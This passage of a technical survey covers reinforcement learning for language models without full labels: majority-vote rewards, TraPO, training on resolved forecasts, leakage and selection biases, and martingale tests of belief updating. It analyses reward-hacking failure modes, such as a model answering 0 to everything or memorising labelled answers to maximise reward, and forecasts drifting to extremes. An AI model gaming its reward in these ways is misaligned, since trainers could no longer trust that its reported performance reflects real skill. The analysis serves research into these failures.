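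This works because correct votes push the parameters in the same direction, while unrelated errors push in different directions. Quadrupling the batch size makes the combined push of the correct votes four times as strong but only doubles that of the unrelated errors. If each reward independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, the average update keeps its direction and shrinks to 60% of its size. Wilson and colleagues found that, on five models, majority-vote updates pointed on average in the same direction as updates from correct labels, within measurement error.

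Errors that follow a common pattern don't cancel. Reversing a random 30% of the correct rewards left the direction of the update unchanged, but reversing the same share by a single rule based on response length destroyed it. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail on widely held misconceptions and on problems the model revisits until its errors build up. This fits the results of Shafayat and colleagues, who also saw a collapse on one of their easier training sets after more than two passes through it. A model that answers 0 to everything makes the same error on every problem in the batch. Even without a collapse, training on correct labels finished ahead in Wilson and colleagues' comparison.

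These findings suggest that anchors should target errors shared by many problems, since the rest of the batch can outweigh isolated ones. Shafayat and colleagues propose using a small set of labelled problems to decide when to stop training. This preserves the model's peak performance but can't raise it. Those labels also can't serve as audit anchors, because they influence which model the trainer keeps. The same applies to labels used to choose λ.

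Labelled problems can also enter the reward directly. Suppose an ordinary model gets 60% of labelled problems right, and its attempts on unlabelled problems agree with the majority answer 70% of the time. With weight λ on agreement, its reward is 0.6 + 0.7λ. A model that answers 0 to everything gets a reward of λ if none of the labelled answers is 0, so the ordinary model gets a higher reward only if λ is below 2. But a model that memorises the labelled answers and gives 0 everywhere else gets 1 + λ, which is higher than the ordinary model's reward at any weight. A small labelled set that the model sees repeatedly is therefore a weak safeguard on its own.

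### Using labels to select unlabelled problems

Besides mixing labelled problems into majority-vote training, *TraPO* uses them to decide which unlabelled ones the model should learn from. After a warm-up on labelled problems alone, the loss becomes

$$L=L_{\text{labelled}}+M\odot L_{\text{unlabelled}},$$

where M is 1 for each unlabelled problem that the method selects and 0 for the rest. In effect, every unlabelled problem has its own λ.

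To set M, the method tracks the share of successful attempts at each problem over time, where success means a correct answer for a labelled problem and agreement with the majority for an unlabelled one. It then measures how closely each unlabelled problem's history resembles the average history of the labelled ones. The measure is cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of change and ignores the overall level. The method keeps the unlabelled problems that match most closely.

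Suppose the success rate on the labelled problems rises from 20% to 50% to 80%. An unlabelled problem whose agreement goes from 30% to 50% to 70% has a similarity of 0.99. One whose agreement stays at 90% has a similarity of 0.90, so the method is more likely to leave it out. This can filter out answers the model was confident in throughout. But a wrong answer that gains support at the same pace as correct ones gets a perfect score, because the history records only agreement. The filter is still useful. In the paper's own check, accuracy on the best-matching tenth of unlabelled problems was more than 40 percentage points higher than on the worst-matching tenth.

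The main experiments also used Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks and on three tests of science and general knowledge.

| Training data | Method | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| 45,000 unlabelled | Majority vote | 38.2 | 52.4 |
| 1,000 labelled | Correct answers | 39.4 | 52.1 |
| 1,000 labelled, 3,000 unlabelled | Correct answers plus majority vote | 39.2 | 50.2 |
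| 1,000 labelled, 3,000 unlabelled | TraPO | 42.6 | 56.1 |
| 4,000 labelled | Correct answers | 43.1 | 56.7 |
| 4,000 labelled, 12,000 unlabelled | TraPO | 45.6 | 59.7 |
| 45,000 labelled | Correct answers | 45.5 | 57.3 |

Training on 1,000 labelled problems alone gave better results in mathematics than majority voting on 45,000 unlabelled problems. Adding the two kinds of reward together did not improve on the labels alone, and the best of the other simple combinations reached only 40.0 in mathematics. Choosing which unlabelled problems to use added 3.2 points in mathematics, nearly as much as labelling all 4,000 problems would have.

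The paper's abstract claims that TraPO with 4,000 labels outperformed training with 45,000 labels on all benchmarks, but it scored lower on two of the mathematics tests, AMC and the 2024 AIME, and tied on a third. Its average lead in mathematics was only 0.1 points, though its lead in other subjects was larger, at 2.4 points. These results support using far fewer labels on this kind of problem, where pretraining had already given the model much of the knowledge it needed.

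On another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training without labels collapsed within tens of steps, while TraPO continued to improve. Selection also mattered more when the labelled and unlabelled problems came from different fields. With 1,000 labelled mathematics problems and 1,000 unlabelled problems from other subjects, adding majority voting without selection gave 35.2 in mathematics and 45.8 elsewhere, well below the scores from the 1,000 mathematics labels alone. TraPO reached 41.0 and 56.9, compared with 41.9 and 57.8 for a model trained on 2,000 labels.

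## Training on forecasts that have resolved

In reinforcement learning, the outcome of an event can stand in for the correct answer, because the model's forecast can be scored against it. But waiting for outcomes makes training slow, so most researchers ask the model about events that have already happened but came after its training data ended.

### From old news to a reward

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) start with an archive of dated news articles and choose a cutoff date. They generate a yes-or-no question about a later event, using only articles from before the cutoff. The predictor, the model being trained, reads the question and some of these earlier articles, reasons in writing and ends with a probability. A second language model, the resolver, reads later articles and determines whether the event happened. The resolver never sees the forecasts and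 its parameters stay fixed, so the predictor can't influence its verdict.

The predictor makes four forecasts for each question, each with its own reasoning. The training program scores each forecast against the outcome and subtracts the average of the four scores to get that forecast's advantage. It then makes reasoning with a positive advantage more likely and reasoning with a negative advantage less likely. This is a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

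Suppose an event has a true chance of 70% and the four forecasts are 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. The reward in *Future-as-Label* is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened.

| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it doesn't | Average advantage | Average if the program also divides by the group's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
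| 50% | −0.25 | +0.41 | −0.049 | −0.63 |
| 60% | −0.06 | +0.19 | +0.011 | −0.09 |
| 70% | +0.09 | −0.10 | +0.033 | +0.27 |
| 80% | +0.22 | −0.50 | +0.005 | +0.45 |

Training strengthens the 80% forecast most if the event happens, and the 50% forecast most if it doesn't. The correct forecast gains the most only on average, over many similar questions.

The last column shows a problem with the original version of GRPO, which also divides each advantage by the spread of scores in the group. The spread is larger when the event doesn't happen, so dividing by it shrinks the penalty for a confident forecast that turns out wrong. As a result, the overconfident 80% forecast is the most strongly rewarded in this example. Turtel and colleagues subtract the average but don't divide by the spread.

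### How many outcomes it takes

To see how slowly outcomes separate two forecasters, suppose one always says 70% and the other always says 60%, and the true chance is 70%. On each question, the difference between their Brier scores is

$$(0.6-y)^2-(0.7-y)^2,$$

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The 70% forecaster gains 0.07 when the event happens and loses 0.13 when it doesn't. This averages out to the gain of 0.01 calculated earlier. The standard deviation is 0.2 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092, which is nine times the gain.

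With n independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.092/√n. The expected gap reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, when

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times 0.0917}{0.01}\right)^2\approx 323 .$$

It takes about 320 questions to distinguish a correct 70% forecast from a mistaken 60%. Even then, the observed gap will fall short of the threshold about half the time, and raising the chance of passing to 80% takes about 660 questions. With ten questions, the worse forecaster gets the better score 35% of the time. Halving the difference between the forecasts quadruples the number of questions needed, so it takes about 80 to tell 70% from 50% and about 1,300 to tell 70% from 65%.

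The calculation assumes that the outcomes are independent, but a single event often settles many questions. A surprise change in interest rates, for example, can decide questions about mortgages, share prices and exchange rates all at once. Suppose the questions come in groups of m, and the outcomes within each group have a correlation of ρ. If the two forecasters differ in the same direction on every question, the required number becomes

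$$n \approx 323\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

With groups of 20, the trainer needs about 940 questions if the correlation is 0.1 and about 2,200 if it is 0.3. Adding more questions to the same groups has limited value, because at a correlation of 0.1 a group never counts for more than ten independent questions. The trainer therefore needs at least 33 groups at that correlation, however many questions each one contains.

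Training can still correct a mistake that affects thousands of questions, such as general overconfidence. Learning the right probability for a rare type of event is much harder. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of American presidential elections, which happen only every four years and differ each time.

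Lee and colleagues suggest using prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events, as additional training labels. If an event's true chance is 70%, a market price of 65% is closer to it than the outcome, which counts as either 0% or 100%. But if the market is always five points too low on events of this type, the average of their outcomes becomes more accurate than the price after about 84 independent events. The researchers therefore recommend relying on prices when there are few similar events and on outcomes when there are many. A model trained on prices alone would also struggle to beat the market. They describe an earlier compromise that accepted any forecast between the market price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome.

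Wrong resolutions also distort training. If the resolver reports the wrong outcome at random 5% of the time, events with a true chance of 95% appear to happen only 90.5% of the time. Training on these outcomes makes confident forecasts too cautious.

### Four experiments

Three other experiments have used outcomes as rewards. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used questions answered with a name or a place instead of yes or no. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on events that had not happened yet. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards.

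| Experiment | Model | Training questions | Horizon | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandak and colleagues, December 2025 | Qwen3-8B | 52,183 | At least a month between the retrieved news and the resolution | Accuracy plus Brier score |
| Turtel and colleagues, January 2026 | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | Days to several weeks | Log score |
| Han and colleagues, April 2026 | Three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters | 500 a day for eight days, before discards | One day | Brier score |
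| Turtel and colleagues, August 2026 | GPT-OSS-120B | 7,076 | 7 to 90 days | Five proper scoring rules |

*Future-as-Label* reports that training lowered the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 questions written by people for the forecasting platform Metaculus. An untrained model with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211. On 500 generated questions, the trained model improved from 0.243 to 0.198. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model made little difference.

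The original model was barely better than answering 50% to everything, which scores 0.25, so it had a lot of room to improve. Much of the improvement was in calibration, or how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. The average calibration error on the Metaculus questions fell from 0.218 to 0.104.

Chandak and colleagues used open-ended questions because a model with poor reasoning can still be right half the time on yes-or-no questions. Their model gives an answer and the probability q that it is correct. The reward combines an accuracy term, given for a correct answer, with a Brier term, which is 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. Calibration suffered when they used only the accuracy term, because it doesn't depend on q. With only the Brier term, the model explored too little on hard questions.

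This may follow from the formula. If an answer has a chance c of being right and the model reports c, the expected Brier reward is c². Finding an answer with a 10% chance instead of a 5% chance raises the expected reward by only 0.0075. The accuracy reward adds another 0.05 to that increase, and because it doesn't depend on the stated probability q, reporting the true probability still maximizes the expected reward.

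Their trained model matched much larger proprietary models on questions from May to August 2025. Training on outcomes also made its long-term forecasts much more consistent on the checks that Paleka and colleagues had developed, although the reward contained no consistency loss. By contrast, correcting forecasts for consistency had not reliably made them more accurate.

The models in *FutureWorld* had to search the web before each forecast, so training could also improve their searches. Each evening the system posed 500 questions about the next day, and a day later it looked up the outcomes and updated the models. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved over eight days. But Han and colleagues compared all the daily versions on a single day, using the same 500 questions. Because some outcomes could share causes, this test may provide far less evidence than 500 independent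 questions would.

The comparison of scoring rules kept the data, starting model and number of training steps the same and changed only the reward. The Beta(2,8) rule gives most weight to errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to errors near 50%. AUROC here is the chance that an event that happened received a higher probability than one that didn't.

| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
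|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

All five rules improved the Brier score on the 965 test questions. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, so always answering 28.5% would score 0.204. The trained models gave low probabilities more often than the original model did, but were only modestly better at ranking events. This suggests that a good part of the gain came from better calibration.

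The scores for the log and Brier rewards differ by only 0.0005, a gap that would take thousands of questions to confirm. A statistical model of the errors showed a clearer difference. The log reward produced forecasts with less random variation, while the Brier reward led the forecasting model to use more of the relevant information. This difference persisted when Turtel and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds. They tested only one base model and one dataset, so the results don't establish which reward is best.

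### Answers that leak into training

Training on a resolved forecast doesn't teach a model to forecast if the outcome has already leaked to it. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang et al., 2026) distinguishes leaks through pretraining data from leaks through the material that the model reads before it answers.

Using only events from after the model's training data ended prevents pretraining leaks, but developers don't always publish that date. Qwen3 has no official cutoff, and when Chandak and colleagues asked the models for one, the answers varied, most often giving October 2023 or June 2024. The researchers therefore tested only on events after April 2025, when the developer released the models. *Future-as-Label* tested another Qwen3 model on forecasts from February 2025 onwards, so some leakage is possible. The original model's score of 0.247 makes it unlikely that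 it had memorized many of the outcomes.

Search engines are a common source of the other kind of leak, because publishers update articles without changing the date and later events can affect which results appear first. Chandak and colleagues instead used fixed monthly snapshots of the news and retrieved only articles from at least a month before the question resolved.

The question can also leak the answer. The researchers generated each question from an article that reported the outcome, and more than 40% of the selected questions leaked information despite instructions to avoid this. A second language model rewrote the revealing passages, and the researchers discarded any question that still contained the answer. Without this step, training made the model worse at forecasting. Some leakage is hard to edit out. For example, "Who will be confirmed as the new prime minister of Ukraine by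 17 July?" implies that somebody will be confirmed by then. *Future-as-Label* avoids this by generating questions only from articles published before the outcome.

Live forecasting removes both kinds of leak because the outcome doesn't exist yet. But a model that searches the web can copy the current odds from a prediction market. Han and colleagues allowed this and left the study of its effect on training to later work. A trainer who wants forecasts that don't depend on the market can block prediction market sites.

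### Questions that resolve early

A question such as "Will this happen by the end of December?" can resolve to "yes" at any time, but usually resolves to "no" only at the deadline. Suppose a trainer asks 1,000 such questions in January, and 300 of the events will happen, spread evenly over the year. By the end of March, 75 questions will have resolved, all to "yes". A model trained on those 75 would learn to answer 100%, although its forecasts across all 1,000 questions should average 30%.

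To avoid this, the trainer should select questions by their deadlines and wait until every deadline in the batch has passed. Selecting by actual closing dates doesn't work, because it could include an event that happened well before its deadline and exclude a similar one that was still undecided. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used such a rule for its dataset of 1,568 prediction-market events with dated news, requiring each test event to open and close within the same three months.

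Late results can cause a similar bias. In *FutureWorld*, about 36% of outcomes weren't available when the system looked for them, and it discarded those questions. Suppose 300 of 1,000 events happen, and the system finds the outcomes for 240 of those and for 400 of the 700 that don't happen. In the remaining data, events happen 37.5% of the time instead of 30%. Looking again on later days would recover many of the missing outcomes, and Han and colleagues list this as future work.

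Filters meant to improve quality can also depend on the outcome. Ye and colleagues removed events when the market had already given the actual outcome a probability close to 100%, because they considered those questions trivial. Suppose the market gives each of 100 events a 98% chance, and 98 of them happen. This filter would remove those 98 and keep the two that didn't happen, so a model trained on the remaining events would learn to be underconfident about very likely events. Removing all 100 would avoid the problem.

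### Drift towards 0% and 100%

The advantage table also shows why training repeatedly on the same questions is risky. A single outcome always favours either the highest or the lowest forecast in the group, so a model that keeps seeing the same question can increase its reward by moving towards 0% or 100%, until it has effectively memorised the outcome. Lee and colleagues warn that forecasts can become extreme after enough passes through the data, and regard this as a sign that the model is no longer searching and reasoning properly.

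The simplest remedy is to use each question only once. *Future-as-Label* trained for 160 steps with 32 questions each, or one pass through its 5,120 questions. The comparison of scoring rules drew 6,400 times from 7,076 questions, which is less than one pass. Trainers with less data can stop early and use a separate set of resolved questions (not the audit anchors) to decide when.

Lee and colleagues also suggest penalising forecasts that move far from the market price. Turtel and colleagues left out a common reinforcement learning penalty for moving away from the original model, because it would change which forecast earns the highest expected reward. Both of their studies limited probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which prevents infinite penalties under the log score but doesn't stop the drift.

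### Reasoning that fits one outcome

The reward depends only on the final probability, but training strengthens all the reasoning that led to it. Suppose a model misreads a poll, gives an underdog a 90% chance, and the underdog wins. Training then makes the misreading more likely, while a careful argument for 30% gets a negative advantage. The model may learn to argue convincingly for one result instead of weighing several. Over many independent questions, bad arguments should be penalized more often than good ones, but a misleading habit can survive if it happened to produce good forecasts throughout the training period.

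Open-ended questions reduce the problem because a careless guess is much less likely to be right. Lee and colleagues propose, but don't test, extra rewards for sound reasoning and for correct answers to related questions. They also suggest, again without testing it, training on invented alternatives to past events, so that the model has to respond to the evidence instead of recalling what happened.

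Consistency constraints could also help here. The trainer could ask for the probability of the opposite result, or of the same event happening by an earlier date, and penalise contradictory answers. An argument that supports only one result may fail these checks, though a model can also produce a false argument that passes them. None of the four experiments combined a consistency loss with the outcome reward, so the effect of the combination on forecasting remains unknown.

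### AI forecasters against the best people

By late 2026, the best AI systems were about as good as professional forecasters on ordinary short-term questions. In the newest comparison, from Metaculus's FutureEval programme, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 1 December 2026). The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

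This doesn't prove that the two sides are equal, because noise could hide a small difference. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual AI system. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could overtake the professionals by mid-2027.

Other results are consistent with this. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The cup has only about fifty questions a season, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes, so luck has a large effect on the ranking. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting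 company, explains that parity here means the AI and human results were statistically indistinguishable.

General-purpose models without specialised forecasting software do less well. All twelve models in *Forecast-Dojo* were less accurate than past market prices, even with search and calculation tools. The strongest systems usually combine general models with software that guides their research, so their success doesn't show how much outcome-based training contributes.

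Parity also covers a limited range of questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year before the essay appeared, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. Both people and AI systems have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. The only encouraging evidence the essay cites for forecasts decades ahead is a study of 25-year forecasts made by people.

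## The martingale condition on successive forecasts

A trainer can ask a model the same question about 2050 every month. The monthly answers constrain one another even before the outcome is known. If the model gives an event a 50% chance today, but its current information implies that it will give 60% on average next month, it should already give 60%.

This rule is the martingale condition. With $p_t$ for the forecast at time t and $I_t$ for everything the forecaster knows at that time, it requires

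$$p_t=\mathbb{E}[\,p_{t+1}\mid I_t\,].$$

### Deriving the condition

Let X be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast is the expected value of X given what the forecaster knows, so $p_t=\mathbb{E}[X\mid I_t]$ and $p_{t+1}=\mathbb{E}[X\mid I_{t+1}]$. By the law of total expectation, averaging the later forecasts over everything the forecaster might learn gives back the earlier one:

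$$\mathbb{E}[\,p_{t+1}\mid I_t\,]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\mathbb{E}[X\mid I_{t+1}]\mid I_t\,\bigr]=\mathbb{E}[X\mid I_t]=p_t .$$

This step works only if $I_{t+1}$ contains $I_t$, meaning the forecaster forgets nothing. A language model that searches the web afresh for each forecast may not meet this condition, because in June it can miss an article it found in May.

Suppose the forecast is 0.5 today, and a poll tomorrow will move it to 0.7 or 0.3 with equal chance. The average of tomorrow's forecasts is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5, so the martingale condition holds. If the move to 0.7 had a 75% chance, the average would be 0.6, and today's forecast should be 0.6 too.

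A forecast can satisfy the condition even when it is more likely to fall than to rise. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in each of the three months before a deadline. The forecast starts at 27.1%. After the first month, it has a 90% chance of falling to 19% and a 10% chance of jumping to 100%, which averages 27.1%. A tester who kept only the questions still open would see only falls and would wrongly blame the forecaster, so the test data must include questions that resolved early.

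### Does the earlier forecast predict the change?

For a single question, nobody can observe the average over everything the forecaster might have learned. But a tester can collect pairs of successive forecasts on many questions and fit a line to them:

$$p_{t+1}-p_t=a+b\,p_t+\text{error}.$$

If the forecasts satisfy the condition, a and b should both be close to zero. A positive slope b means high forecasts tend to rise further and low ones to fall further. A negative slope means forecasts tend to drift back towards the middle, as they would if the forecaster had overreacted to earlier news. The intercept a matters too, because a forecaster that raises every forecast by five percentage points has a slope of zero and an intercept of 0.05.

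This test uses no outcomes, but it needs many forecasts. If the earlier forecasts have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points and the changes have a standard deviation of 10, the standard error of the slope is about 0.4/√n for n independent pairs. A slope of 0.04 reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance at about 380 pairs. News that affects many questions at once raises the number of pairs needed, as it also does in tests that use outcomes.

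A slope of zero is also only partial evidence of the martingale condition, which requires that nothing the forecaster knew could predict the change. Last month's change, for example, might still predict this month's.

### Comparing movement with the uncertainty removed

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, derived a test based on how much a forecaster's mind changes. They measure movement by the squared change in the forecast. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and zero for a forecast of 0% or 100%. If a forecast p is followed by p′, then

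$$(p'-p)^2-\bigl[p(1-p)-p'(1-p')\bigr]=(2p-1)(p-p').$$

The left side is the movement minus the uncertainty removed. On the right, the forecaster already knows 2p − 1 when making the first forecast, and p − p′ averages zero by the martingale condition. So the expected movement equals the expected uncertainty removed, over one step or any number of steps. No uncertainty remains once the question resolves, so the expected total movement from an initial forecast $p_0$ is $p_0(1-p_0)$, or 0.25 from a start of 0.5. The polling example confirms this:

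| Forecasts up to resolution | Chance | Total movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.7, 1 | 35% | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 |
| 0.5, 0.7, 0 | 15% | 0.04 + 0.49 = 0.53 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 1 | 15% | 0.04 + 0.49 = 0.53 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0 | 35% | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 |

The average is 0.7 × 0.13 + 0.3 × 0.53 = 0.25. The test also works before resolution. The poll changes the forecast by 0.2, so the movement is 0.2² = 0.04, and the uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.21.

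Sometimes a single question is enough to fail a forecaster. If a sound forecast starts at 50%, its total movement can exceed 5 at most 5% of the time, since otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 0.25. The 2019 working version of the paper lowers the limit of 5 to about 2.07, which 13 swings between 30% and 70% would exceed. Too little movement in a single series doesn't show that the forecaster is unsound, because a sound forecast can reach certainty in tiny steps.

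A tester would usually calculate the difference between movement and uncertainty removed for many pairs of forecasts, then check whether the average is close to zero. Augenblick and Rabin suggest relying on the standard statistical test only if the total movement in the data is at least 3. Reaching that total takes about a dozen resolved questions whose forecasts start at 50%, but detecting a small error takes many more.

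They applied the test to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, movement in the forecasts exceeded the reduction in uncertainty by 20%, which suggests that people overreacted to news or gave too little weight to what they already knew. In a large sports betting market, the two quantities were nearly equal after Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid price fluctuations that looked like trading noise.

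Random measurement error produces false signs of overreaction in both tests. If an error raises the first reading, the forecast then appears to fall. Suppose a perfect forecaster's probabilities have a standard deviation of 20 points across questions, and each reading adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The expected slope is −0.05²/(0.2² + 0.05²), or about −0.06. The errors also add 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 to the expected movement at each step. If the true forecasts typically move by ten points, a movement of 0.1² = 0.01, the measured movement is 50% too large. This error matters for language models because researchers often use a second model to estimate the first one's beliefs from its text.

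### Belief changes during reasoning

Most tests on language models measure how beliefs change while the model reasons or answers repeatedly, not how they change over weeks of real news. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) treat a chain of reasoning as a series of beliefs. GPT-4o read each step and rated the model's belief from 0 to 1. Their score is the slope b from the regression, and they interpret a positive score as belief entrenchment, a tendency to move further towards what the model already believed.

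They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question. The forecasting questions came from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. The value-laden questions came from ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions and invite counterarguments. For paper review, the model had to decide whether a machine learning conference should accept a submission, given its abstract and reviews. They ran each model under three conditions: no special instructions, instructions to think critically, and instructions to favour its initial view.

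When the models reasoned alone, 51 of the 54 combinations had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper review and 0.103 for value-laden questions. Each score is a slope per step of reasoning, so if a slope of 0.037 applied to each of ten steps, a 20-point gap between two initial beliefs would grow to about 29 points. Instructions to think critically barely changed the overall average, which was 0.072 with them and 0.075 without.

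Independent reading errors can't explain the positive scores, because such errors lower the slope. But the result depended on the form of reasoning. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero, and 12 were negative.

A positive slope also doesn't prove that the reasoning did harm. Suppose a model's first forecasts are too cautious. It gives 40% to events that happen 30% of the time and 60% to events that happen 70% of the time, and reasoning then corrects both forecasts. The slope is 1, far above anything in the study, yet the expected Brier score improves from 0.22 to 0.21. The condition fails here because the first forecasts were wrong, but the regression alone can't distinguish this case from one where reasoning makes the model overconfident.

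He and colleagues have some evidence for the second explanation. Forecasting set-ups with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. A score near 0 corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, and a score of 0.04 corresponded to one worse than 0.25. They controlled for the model and the instructions in some comparisons, but this is still a correlation across set-ups and doesn't establish their claim that entrenchment causes the loss of accuracy. They found no such relationship for paper review, possibly because acceptance decisions are unreliable.

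### Responses to news and experiments

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, came closer to a test across calendar time. They made 1,613 pairs, each consisting of a Metaculus question and news that appeared after it opened. They had each model forecast as of the opening date, then again as of the news date with the headline included. They compared the change in the model's forecast with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast over the same period.

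Yuan and colleagues tested six small open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The models' stated forecasts matched the direction of the crowd's forecast (up, down or still) in only 22% to 35% of cases. Picking one of the three at random would match a third of the time. When asked directly which way the news should move the forecast, the best model was right 49% of the time, but only 44% when it was also given all the earlier news.

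They conclude that the models often get the direction right but change their forecasts far too little. The results for stated forecasts don't support the claim about direction, and the method makes the claim about size hard to judge. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't express a shift of two percentage points, while any movement in the crowd's forecast counted as a change. The crowd may also have reacted to news that the models never saw. Models this small are also a poor guide to the systems that now forecast about as well as professionals.

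*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite problem. Five frontier models chose which experiments to run in areas such as protein engineering and catalysis, received the results from existing datasets, and chose again. A language model judge read the models' reasoning and estimated the probability they assigned to each option being part of the best candidate. A second estimate, based on the experiments the models chose, agreed well with the first (a correlation of 0.76).

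Akke and colleagues applied the regression and movement tests, correcting both for measurement error. The models' forecasts moved too much, and the regression slopes were negative, whether the instructions named the chemicals or replaced their names with generic labels. The largest movement came after the first batch of results. So the models overreacted to new data rather than relying too heavily on what they had learned in pretraining.

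The findings of entrenchment and overreaction needn't conflict, because the models in *Martingale Score* received no new data while they reasoned, whereas those in the laboratory task received a few noisy measurements. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. If language models share this pattern, the average slope over all news could be close to zero even though the model handles almost every kind of news badly. A tester should therefore compute the slope separately for minor and major news.

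### Repeated answers to one question

A model can also break the condition without receiving new evidence. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, showed models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4 50 simulated coin tosses and had them continue the sequence. The generated tosses contain no new information about the coin, so the predicted share of heads should stay the same on average. Most models passed when they generated 25 tosses, but failures were more frequent with 100.

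Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, similarly had Llama-3.1-8B answer ordinary multiple-choice questions, each many times in a row with its previous answers in view. The average probability of each option drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

They reduced the early drift in two ways. One was to add to the prompt a few "seed" answers that the model had given when asked the question normally. The other was to fine-tune the model with a consistency loss that moves its early predictions towards its later ones. The table shows results on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, using a multiple-choice version of the Brier score.

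| Source of the answer | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary question | 78% | 0.107 | 0.345 |
| Long run of repeated answers | 50% | 0.127 | 0.643 |
| Long run after five seed answers | 78% | 0.197 | 0.432 |
| Fine-tuned model with five seed answers | 77% | 0.067 | 0.330 |

In the study in the second row, the model was left to repeat itself and settled on stable probabilities that were much less accurate than its ordinary answer. Fine-tuning with five seed answers improved calibration and the Brier score on all three benchmarks, with little change in accuracy. But with one seed answer, the Brier score was worse than the ordinary answer's on two of them. Kim and colleagues point out that their method stabilises beliefs whether or not they are correct.

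### Forecasts that pass without being right

A forecaster that always answers 50% passes the movement test because it never moves and never removes any uncertainty. The regression can't detect a problem either, because the earlier forecasts don't vary and the slope is undefined. Including outcomes in the movement test doesn't help, because whichever way a question resolves, the final jump is 0.5, and its square equals the 0.25 of uncertainty that it removes. The movement test misses every error in updating from 50%, because the factor 2p − 1 is then zero. A forecaster that always goes from 50% to 75% would pass the test on that step, although its average change of 25 points is an obvious violation of the martingale condition.

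Outcomes can expose constant 50% forecasts in other ways. If only 30% of the events happen, the average change at resolution is −20 points. If half of them happen, the average change is zero, and you can see the problem only by comparing Brier scores with those of a more informative forecaster. This weakness matters more when the condition is a training target, because a model can easily satisfy it by always answering 50%.

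Forecasts that do respond to evidence can also pass. If $p_t$ satisfies the condition, so does its reversal, $1-p_t$. Both have the same slope, movement and uncertainty at every date, so neither test can distinguish them before resolution. Burns and colleagues' probe could not rule out the same reversal, which here applies to a whole series of forecasts.

A subtler failure is that a model can pass these tests while forecasting the wrong event. Suppose the question is whether a company will still exist in 2040, but the model in effect estimates whether the company's share price will have risen by then. It may interpret each piece of news correctly for that purpose and never make a predictable update, so its forecasts can pass every test until 2040 and still be badly wrong about the company's survival. A forecaster that ignores relevant news can also pass, since its forecasts may be correct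 for someone who never saw that news.

Some false models of the world do fail the test before the outcome is known. If a model assigns equal probability to good and bad polls, but three in four are good, its forecasts will rise on average before any election takes place. Real data therefore test whether the model assigns the right probabilities to new evidence, as well as whether its forecasts are consistent with each other. The test can't detect errors in those probabilities if the tester averages over futures the model generates, as in the repeated-answer experiments, because the same errors then affect both the current forecast and the average of later forecasts.

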